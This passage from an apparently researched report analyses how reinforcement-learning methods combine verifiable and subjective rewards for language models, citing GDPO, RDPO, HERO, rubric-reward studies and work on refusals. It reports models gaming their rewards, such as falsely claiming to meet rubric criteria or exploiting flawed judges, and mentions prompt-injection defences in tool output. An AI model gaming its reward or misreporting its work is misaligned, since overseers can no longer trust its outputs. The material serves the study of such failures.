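Their experiment on tool calling, in which a model writes structured commands for software tools, supports the method but complicates the case against dividing by the standard deviation. Over five runs with a small Qwen model, GDPO achieved 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division achieved 29.3% accuracy and never formatted its output correctly. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. A likely explanation is that the division magnified the format reward in groups where correctness was equal, so the same magnification that ruined Wang's agents may have enabled this model to learn the format.

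*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applied GDPO to a pair of rewards closer to correctness plus writing. It trained an image generator on a yes/no checklist of whether the image matched the request and a reward model's estimate of which image people would prefer. Training on either reward alone lowered the other score, but training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. Crowding out in that setting therefore came from leaving a reward out, and the two rewards were compatible once both had a real influence.

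### Why the easy reward rises first

Two rewards with equal influence on training can still improve at different rates, because one may be much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. The correctness score then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

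The researchers next tried to protect correctness in a larger model by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a US maths competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. If a model can shorten most of its answers with little loss of correctness, even a modest reward for brevity may be enough to make it do so. Under GRPO, the weight on length also cancels in every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

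Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. In general, a conditional reward sets the easy reward r₁ to zero unless the hard reward r₂ reaches some threshold. The table shows the results on AIME for the larger model.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
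| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last method improved on the starting model's accuracy, and it still eliminated most of the overlong answers. Changing the weight on length also had more predictable effects once the reward was conditional.

Both rewards in this experiment were verifiable, since a program counted the tokens and compared the answers. The finding is therefore about how easy a reward is to earn, and isn't direct evidence about the effect of verifiability. If the easy reward were a judge's score for a friendly tone, the same process could favour the subjective reward at the expense of correctness. The two goals also conflicted, because a shorter answer leaves less room for reasoning. Without a run that rewarded correctness alone, the experiment can't show how much of the lost accuracy came from that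 conflict and how much from the way the rewards were combined.

In the worked example, a conditional reward that gives judge scores only to correct responses makes the totals 1.60, 1.70, 0 and 0, and GRPO's advantages 0.94, 1.06, −1.00 and −1.00. C, a well-written wrong answer, no longer earns anything. When all the responses are wrong, they all earn zero, so the bonus can't dominate as it did for Wang's agents. However, the judge scores now mostly repeat the correctness scores, and the gap in advantage between A and B, which differ only in writing, shrinks from 0.22 to 0.12. When all the responses are correct, the judge scores alone still determine the update.

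### When rewards overlap

Rewards can also measure some of the same things. If a reward model and a rubric both favour well-organized answers, adding their scores counts organization twice. Bai and colleagues designed RDPO to address both this double counting and unequal spread.

RDPO first puts the rewards on a common scale. It ranks the responses to a prompt, compresses large gaps between neighbouring scores, and maps the results onto a bell curve, so that one extreme score can't dominate the update. It then uses recent training batches to estimate a matrix Σ of how the rewards vary together, and whitens the scaled rewards by multiplying their vector by Σ^(−1/2). The resulting quantities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and RDPO adds them up.

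With two rewards of equal variance, whitening changes the size of the whole update but not how the responses to a prompt compare with one another. If the rewards have a correlation of ρ, their sum after whitening is (z₁ + z₂)/√(1 + ρ), which is the ordinary sum of the standardized rewards divided by a constant. The update is therefore smaller when the rewards are positively correlated and larger when they are negatively correlated. Whitening can change the relative weights of the rewards only when there are three or more.

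Bai and colleagues trained Meituan's LongCat-Flash model on four types of prompt. Maths and coding prompts each had a correctness reward and a length reward. Instruction-following prompts had a rule-based check and a rubric, and writing prompts had a length reward, a reward model and a rubric. No judge scored the writing in maths answers, so maths correctness and writing quality were never added together in one reward. Training on one could still affect the other, because all the prompts updated the same model.

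The researchers also used conditional rewards. For example, if a writing response had a rubric score below 0.5, its reward model score could not exceed its rubric score. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| Writing (WritingBench) | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
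| Maths (AIME 2025) | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 63.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

Even with GRPO, writing improved while maths and most of the coding scores slipped, the opposite of drift toward the measurable objective. RDPO scored higher than GRPO on every benchmark in the table, though its coding gains over the starting model were mixed. The starting model may have had little room to improve in maths, since it already scored 98.6% on another maths benchmark. Bai and colleagues did not test GDPO on this model, so the results don't show how much whitening contributed.

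A smaller model from the same family had the opposite result. Its creative-writing score was 30.1 before training, 26.1 after GRPO, 24.0 after GDPO and 21.5 after RDPO. Over the same sequence, its instruction-following score rose from 72.6 to 83.6. Crowding out would produce this pattern, and the pattern was stronger under the methods designed to balance the rewards. Chance may explain some of the decline, since each method has a single score and no margin of error, but equalizing the rewards' influence did not guarantee better writing.

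*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the number that GRPO divides by. It subtracts the average from the summed rewards, as GRPO does, then divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. In the worked example, the rewards have a correlation of −0.71, so the divisor is √(1 + 1 − 1.41), or 0.77, and the advantages are 0.52, 0.65, −0.52 and −0.65. These are GRPO's advantages multiplied by a constant. C is still penalized almost as much as D, because the relative influence of the two rewards still depends on their spread.

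The method does change how much each prompt counts. For the four correct responses with judge scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, only one reward varies, so the divisor is 1. The best response gets an advantage of 0.0075, compared with 1.73 under GRPO. CorrGRPO therefore avoids magnifying tiny judge differences, but it also doesn't magnify differences in an important reward with a small spread. Hu and colleagues consider this a strength because it preserves the developer's weights.

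The experiments covered coding, tool calling and agent security, mostly with rewards that a program could check. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with CorrGRPO on seven rewards passed an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO, 47.3% for GRPO and 47.6% before training. In the security experiment, agents earned one reward for completing the user's task and another for not carrying out malicious instructions hidden in tool output. An agent can earn the second reward by doing very little. On a benchmark not used in training, one model completed 65% of ordinary tasks before training, 30% after GRPO and 60% after CorrGRPO. Changing only the divisor therefore prevented most of this loss, even though it kept the relative weights within each prompt the same.

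### Letting the verifier rank first

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes HERO, a method that prevents the reward model from overriding the verifier. HERO separates correct responses from incorrect ones, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set to fit a narrow band. In one setting, incorrect responses receive between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. An incorrect response can't outrank a correct one, however highly the reward model scored it.

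For the four responses in the worked example, HERO's advantages would be 0.90, 1.09, −0.90 and −1.09, almost the same as GRPO's. The judge scores vary so little here that simple addition already ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. HERO guarantees that ranking whatever the scale of the scores, which matters because many reward models give scores that range over tens of points, and adding those directly could overwhelm a 0/1 reward.

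The bands matter only in groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. If all the responses are correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the width of the band, and the reward model alone determines the training signal. Tao and colleagues want the reward model to contribute in these groups because the verifier can't distinguish between the responses. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. As written, its formula multiplies every reward in the group by this weight, so GRPO's division would cancel it too. The weight has an effect only if the developer applies it after the division or leaves the division out.

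The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems whose answers a program could easily check. The table shows its average accuracy on problems of this kind and on problems whose answers take forms that programs often fail to recognize.

| Training reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
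| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Simple weighted sums of the two rewards did much worse than HERO, which restricts how the second reward can affect the ranking. When the verifier had 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 of the weight, accuracy on easily checked problems was between 55.9% and 58.7%, no real improvement on the verifier alone. On one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks, the sums reached about 61%, the same as the verifier alone, while HERO reached 73.2%.

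Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the correct ones. On that hard-to-check benchmark, accuracy was 62.2% when the reward model ranked neither group, 65.2% when it ranked only correct answers, and 68.4% when it ranked only wrong ones. A conditional reward would give up the larger gain, since it treats all wrong answers alike. But the reward model in this experiment predicts whether a maths solution is correct, so a high-scoring wrong answer may be a near miss. A judge of writing quality would favour the most polished wrong answer, and rewarding that is less obviously useful. HERO's results show that a verifier and a reward model can work well together when both measure correctness, but not whether they would when the reward model measures writing quality.

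### Avoiding a single sum

Two other methods avoid adding the rewards. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that standardizing each reward still sets weights implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still interfere with each other within each update. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate mode of the model for each reward, plus one that captures bad responses. It combines the modes when the model generates a response, so a developer can change the balance without retraining. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestion of giving different tasks to different workers, except that all the modes use the same underlying parameters, so training on one reward can still affect the others.

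On science questions, PRISM's overall score was 17.8 points higher than the best alternative for one small model, but only 0.6 points higher for another. Much of the larger gain came from formatting. On the harder of the two benchmarks, that model followed the required format 81% of the time with PRISM and 26% with GDPO, while its accuracy was 33% with PRISM and 28% with GDPO.

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, which instead learns only from comparisons that involve no trade-off. POLPO ranks one response above another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a check that the other fails, POLPO leaves the two unranked.

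An experiment with a small program generator, much simpler than a language model, illustrates the danger of summing rewards. The generator had to write programs that print one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and a combined word for multiples of both. Each number from 1 to 60 was a test. After sampling 153,600 programs, a generator trained with GRPO on the share of tests passed 98% of them on average. But it had only a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33, the only number in the range divisible by both 3 and 11. The generator trained with POLPO passed that test 99% of the time.

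POLPO's experiments used yes/no checks, but the same rule could apply to a judge score. In the worked example, it would rank B above A and D, and C above D. It would not rank A, which is correct but badly written, against C, which is wrong but well written. The developer of a maths assistant would probably want A ranked above C, and would have to add that preference to the rule.

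## Why the subjective reward is the weaker signal

Combining two rewards well doesn't help much if one of them is often wrong. A reward model or judge model only estimates what people would think of a response, and its estimates tend to be worst on the unusual responses that training makes more common. Developers who have seen this happen rely less on such rewards, which also makes optimization drift toward the measurable objective.

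### Where the errors come from

A reward model learns from comparisons between pairs of responses to give each response a score, r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the chance that response A beats response B as 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning, and if A's score is 2 higher, it has an 88% chance.

The comparisons can also come from a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model. The developers asked for each comparison four times with the responses in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar overall. These precautions address known biases. When Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, asked Claude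 3.5 Sonnet to compare pieces of writing, it gave the first piece the higher score about 60% of the time, although the better piece came first in exactly half of the pairs.

Raters also disagree, often because neither response is better, and a reward model can still score such responses very differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who didn't, got −18.8. Training on these scores favours one correct answer over the other by 18 points. The best reward models agree with human labels 94% and 84% of the time on two standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks mostly assume that one response is better, so they rarely test for this error. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that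 even a reward model that ranks every better response above every worse one can make it. They propose treating scores as tied when the gap is small compared with the reward model's uncertainty. In their tests on instruction following and maths, this was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and often much better.

Other errors are systematic, and a model can learn to exploit them. Jia and colleagues report that models trained with RLHF often append long explanations of how well their writing meets the request, even when it doesn't. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found the same behavior in training with rubrics. The model increasingly claimed to have satisfied the criteria while leaving out the required derivation, and the judge could still give it a high score.

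A judge with a serious flaw of this kind can appear accurate before training starts. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a judge that is right about typical responses but overrates a rare kind of bad one. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of this bad kind, and the judge scores it one point higher than a good response. A sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones, so the judge would probably look perfect. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, if run to completion, multiplies each response's probability by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of optimization, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 10, the bad kind goes from 0.1% of responses to 96%.

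### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops during optimization. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

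They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. For the simplest method, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the change in the gold score was close to

d(α − βd)

In this formula, α is the initial benefit of optimizing and β (unrelated to the β above) is the rate at which errors erode it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d).

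Random error alone would not necessarily produce the fall in true quality. If the training score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimization would be wasted on noise, but true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or something else also went wrong. Ordinary disagreement among raters may therefore make a reward model inefficient, while a bias that training can exploit makes it harmful.

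Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the starting model only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much additional comparisons help. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

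√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimization stops improving responses and may make them worse. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. People are probably less consistent than that model, so their feedback may do worse. A maths checker doesn't have this limit because it checks each new response directly, so a longer training run needs no new labels from people.

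### What rubrics fix and what they leave open

A rubric replaces the question of which response is better with narrower questions, such as whether a medical answer tells the user to see a doctor. The score is then easier to inspect, but it can still be wrong if the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet or if the rubric leaves out something important.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines both. To measure the first, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted those that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The two judges made much the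 same kinds of mistake, often crediting a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, or accepting a related topic in place of the specific claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes cruder errors, in which a judge gave high scores for information that was entirely absent.

Training with the stronger judge did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, the trained model still won on 85.8% of prompts when judges had the rubric, while the original won on 78.4% when they did not. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can go wrong.

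*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up scores across criteria, because a response can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy advice. The paper compares rubric coverage, the kind of score that training optimized, with appropriateness, which judge models scored using physicians' criteria that were never used in training.

| Small Qwen model | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
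|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer. The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the original model's answers. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem within a single response, since the rubric rewards an easy reminder about as much as a difficult diagnosis.

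Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not change their appropriateness, so length was more a symptom of the problem than its cause. Appropriateness improved when the reward grouped related criteria and gave points only if a response met every criterion in a group. Each group also had a condition that cancelled its points, such as delaying urgent care. Even then, appropriateness remained well below its level before training.

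The same kind of training worked much better on writing. Two judge models that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's writing in at most 1.4% of comparisons. In dialogue, one judge preferred the untrained model in 24% of comparisons and the other in 45%. The rubric reward did the most harm in medicine, which has more right and wrong answers than fiction, so the subjectivity of a task is a poor guide to how easily a model can exploit its reward. But the judges may both favor polished prose in a way that human readers don't. They also disagreed almost completely about science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%.

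Nearly all this evidence uses a stronger model as the standard of quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does too, and cautions that its stronger judge is not ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues did check their judges against medical and science experts, and found that the judges agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another.

Some rubric gains do hold up. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports improvements in answering questions from retrieved documents that also appeared on three measures independent of the training judge. Two of these measures came from judges that saw a reference answer but not the rubric. Having a reference answer makes the task closer to a verifiable one than the title suggests.

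### How an unreliable reward gets less training

These weaknesses influenced DeepSeek's training choices. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of the two models in its report, for 10,400 steps using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

The last training stage of R1, the second model, was a reinforcement learning run of 1,700 steps. Maths, coding and logic problems had rule-based rewards. The developers added general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the final 400 steps, because they found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In their published example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

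In that example, a subjective reward damaged a checkable skill, which is the reverse of the drift this report is about. The example doesn't show that the responses became less helpful, because that would have required a separate measure of helpfulness. DeepSeek could detect the damage because programming is easy to test. If training on maths had made the model's advice worse, the developers might not have noticed. Measurable tasks can therefore influence how developers design the training even when the reward is subjective.

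The short final phase did not leave subjective qualities behind. The table compares R1 before and after the 1,700 steps.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a judge's preferences) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (a judge's preferences) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1746 | 2029 |

The large gains on the first two benchmarks partly reflect what the model trained on. A language model judges both, and the comparisons behind DeepSeek's reward model used ArenaHard's prompt format. The table also can't separate the effect of the last 400 steps from that of the first 1,300. Still, it gives reason not to treat the number of steps as a measure of how much a quality improved.

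If the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments is a fair guide, stopping early is also the right decision, since training past the peak would make responses worse. The drift occurs because a developer can use the rest of the computing budget to keep training on maths as long as there are harder problems to solve, but has to stop training on advice when the reward model becomes unreliable. This makes progress uneven, the mild form of claim (b), without the two skills competing inside the model. DeepSeek partly compensated by training the model to imitate about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other general tasks, alongside about 600,000 examples of reasoning. Other developers, such as Meituan, have trained on both kinds of reward together.

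### Checkable does not mean correct

Models can exploit the gaps in a verifier too. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent create difficult benchmarks for other AI systems. Success could be measured by how poorly those systems scored, but an impossible task or a faulty grader also produces low scores, so an agent that pursued only low scores could make the tasks impossible. The checkable score therefore needed a subjective judgement to make it trustworthy, and the researchers had judge models review each benchmark for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness. In one case, the reviewer found that supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers, which explained why even simple systems scored near the maximum.

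A verifier may also get credit for improvements it did not cause. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that other researchers have obtained substantial gains from RLVR with spurious rewards, so a better benchmark score does not prove that the model learned what the verifier was checking.

Verifiers are easier to repair than reward models. A developer who finds a faulty test can correct it, and the correction applies to every later response. Repairing a reward model takes new comparisons and another training run, and DeepSeek cited the resources needed for retraining as a further reason to avoid neural reward models in reasoning tasks.

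### Turning taste into a test

Another response is to find a checkable stand-in for the subjective quality, as DeepSeek did on a small scale. Its models sometimes mixed Chinese and English in their reasoning, so the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. An experiment on a smaller model showed a slight loss in coding performance, but they kept the reward because readers prefer reasoning in one language. The reward measures one part of readability accurately and ignores the rest, so a muddled argument written entirely in the intended language would receive the maximum reward.

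Writing-Zero applies RLVR to the judge. Jia and colleagues trained a model to read two pieces of writing, write principles suited to the request, critique both pieces and score each from 0 to 10. The judge was rewarded for giving the higher score to the piece marked as better in the preference data, and a program can check whether it did. To train the writing model, they generated a group of responses and picked one at random as a reference. A response earned +1 if the judge consistently scored it above the reference and −1 otherwise. They report that the writing improved steadily, with less reward hacking than under an ordinary reward model.

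This method can verify only whether the judge agrees with past preferences. The writer's reward is still the judge's score, and a new story has no correct score to compare it with. The choice of training data may also have narrowed the judge's standard of quality. The researchers kept about 10,000 of roughly 30,000 pairs of writing samples, choosing those in which an ordinary reward model scored the preferred piece high and well above the other. This filter removes noisy labels, but it probably also removes many of the pairs on which good readers disagree, and it lets the ordinary reward model's biases influence what the judge learns.

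Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, instead train the writing model itself to choose between responses. The model sees a prompt and two responses from a preference dataset, reasons about them and answers A or B, and a program checks the letter. Across seven benchmarks of writing, conversation and instruction following, one model averaged 3.29 points higher with this method than with reward-model training, and another averaged 2.6 points higher.

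Recognizing good writing is a narrower skill than producing it, so the improvement shows transfer from a checkable task to open-ended ones. But training on multiple-choice questions alone made responses very short, because the reward didn't require the model to write at length. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward model's score on a small set of ordinary prompts, with a weight of 0.1. The method reduces the need for a subjective reward but doesn't remove it. The answer key also comes from preference data, so the program may mark a reasonable choice wrong.

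A third approach uses a game with a known correct answer. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give several copies of a model the same task, such as summarizing a document, but one copy, the "spy", receives a version with key information missing. The players then read each other's work and vote on who the spy is. Voters earn a reward for being right, which a program can check because it assigned the role. Writers score higher when fewer players vote for them. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method achieved win rates of 75.4% on summaries and 77.3% on creative writing, and it also improved performance in maths.

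Only the voters' reward is fully verifiable. The writers' reward depends on how other copies of the model read their work, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". The game tests whether a text reveals that its author lacked information. This is close to what readers care about in a summary, because a summary that omits the main finding is a bad one, but it is a much smaller part of what they care about in a story. Voters gain nothing by objecting to a dull story unless dullness helps them identify the spy, the player with the incomplete brief, so they may stop penalizing dullness as they get better at finding the spy.

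## What verifiable rewards do to qualities that nobody rewards

The simplest test of crowding out is to train a model on verifiable rewards alone and then measure a quality those rewards don't cover. Even if that quality falls, the rewards may not be the cause, because developers often change other things at the same time, such as the examples a model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning begins.

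### Admitting ignorance

A maths checker usually gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.05 on average and abstaining earns nothing, so training favours guessing. A developer could change this by subtracting k points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then earns p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, which is better than abstaining only if p is above k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is more than 75% likely.

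Tu and colleagues compared how often models attempt factual questions before and after training for reasoning. In their results below, accuracy and calibration error cover only questions that all the compared models attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
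| 14B, imitation of reasoning examples | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, imitation of reasoning examples | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

(The number of questions differed between families, so the counts are comparable only within one.)

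Abstention collapsed in every family, but reinforcement learning was not needed to cause it. In both Qwen families, the model trained only to imitate worked examples left about as few questions unanswered as the one trained with reinforcement learning, and its calibration was slightly worse. The examples came from DeepSeek-R1, so the Qwen models may have copied a tendency that R1 had learned from its own rewards.

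In the DeepSeek rows, R1 abstained far less than V3 but was more accurate and much better calibrated on the questions both attempted. Neither change can be attributed to verifiable rewards alone, because R1's training also included imitation and, near the end, preference rewards. Whether abstaining less did harm depends on the answers given instead. Tu and colleagues describe accuracy on the newly attempted questions as modest, so a user who can't check the answers probably gets more wrong ones stated with confidence.

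Declines in instruction following are also hard to attribute to verifiable rewards. The declines that Tu and colleagues review are worst in long responses, where a model has to keep to a format or a word limit after pages of reasoning. The length of the reasoning may therefore cause the declines, whatever reward produced it. Tu and colleagues also note similar side effects after reasoning-heavy imitation and RLHF.

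### Skills outside the training tasks

In a cleaner before-and-after test, *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, only on reasoning problems, with rewards for correct answers and correct format. The model was also tested on LISA, where it must locate the part of an image that a sentence describes. The score is the area where the model's region overlaps the correct one, divided by the area that either covers. The model's score fell from 65.1 to 61.0 within 100 steps and to 57.6 after 500.

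The researchers also tried replay, which mixes general tasks back into the training data. In the table, "equal replay" draws equally on each data source and leaves the rewards unweighted. RECAP, their own method, keeps shifting weight toward objectives that are still improving or fluctuating.

| Test | Before training | Reasoning only | Equal replay | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects (LISA) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
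| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| Blind people's questions about photos (VizWiz) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| General image questions (MMBench) | 71.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| Visual maths (MathVerse) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

Reasoning-only training lowered just two of the nine scores that Phan and colleagues report for this model, and the fall in text reading was small. Most general skills improved without any reward of their own. The loss on LISA was real, and the reasoning run probably caused it, because nothing else happened to the model in between. Equal replay reversed the loss but gave up part of the gain in maths. RECAP kept both the LISA score and the maths gain, partly because it moved weight away from the format reward once that reward was near its maximum, after about 50 steps.

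The researchers had switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the fall may be larger than it would have been with the penalty on. They tested the penalty only in combination with replay, so their results don't show how much of the fall it would have prevented by itself.

A program can also score object location, and the replayed data included rewards for it. The model lost the skill because the reasoning run did not reward it, even though a verifiable reward was available. The same repair is harder for tact or good prose. But some of the replayed data had only example answers to imitate, with no reward for correctness, and a developer could supply examples of good writing in the same way.

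Phan and colleagues also tested other groups' reasoning models and found that many did worse at perception than their starting models. These comparisons are harder to interpret. One model, Vision-R1-7B, scored zero on a test of reading diagrams, where the untrained Qwen model scored 67.6. A model that could no longer read diagrams would still get some answers right by chance, so it is more likely that the grader could not recognize its answers.

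### Refusing harmful requests

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and later training can undo it. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study by Cho, Song and colleagues published by Amazon, tested whether RLVR does this. The researchers gave models 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections before and after training on maths or code, and a classifier judged whether each response was harmful. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR. It rose by 24.8 points after training that imitated worked solutions.

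The average conceals a split between the models. The table shows results for the largest collection, with 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Harmful responses before | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% (two algorithms) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (maths), 14.9% (code) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The improvement came entirely from a maths model that had initially complied with most of the harmful requests. Every other model got slightly worse on this collection. The 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 5.8 points is about four standard errors, too large to be chance, although its results on the other four collections barely changed. So RLVR mostly preserved refusals, though the 32-billion-parameter model's RLVR run probably caused one measurable fall.

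The comparison with imitation is uneven because RLVR improved the 32-billion-parameter model's maths much less. Imitation raised its score on AIME, a maths competition, from 13.3% to between 53% and 60%, while RLVR raised it only to 16.7%. Training that had so little effect on the model's maths had little opportunity to change its refusals. Qwen2.5-7B is a better test because RLVR raised its score on another maths benchmark from 64.6% to 78.2%. Its harmful responses increased by only 2.1 points.

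Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect safety to survive. They treat a response as following one of several reasoning paths, each with a probability of success g and a probability of being safe s. Fully optimized training reweights these paths as it did the responses in the flawed-judge example, here by a factor of w = e^(g/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The resulting change in average safety is

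Cov(s, w)/E[w]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's paths. If a path's success has nothing to do with its safety, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

The argument is weaker than the formula suggests. Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 or 0.001, so a path that always succeeds would end up at least e^1000 times more favoured than one that never does, and even a slight link between success and safety could matter a great deal. The formula also applies to each prompt separately. Maths training contains no harmful requests, so it can affect how the model responds to them only through parameters that all prompts share, which the theory leaves out. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early, which may have done more to protect refusals than the penalty did.

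Tu and colleagues, by contrast, cite high success rates for attacks on reasoning models. The two findings are compatible because Cho and colleagues asked each harmful question directly, whereas the attacks in the work Tu and colleagues cite often involve trying many variations until one works.

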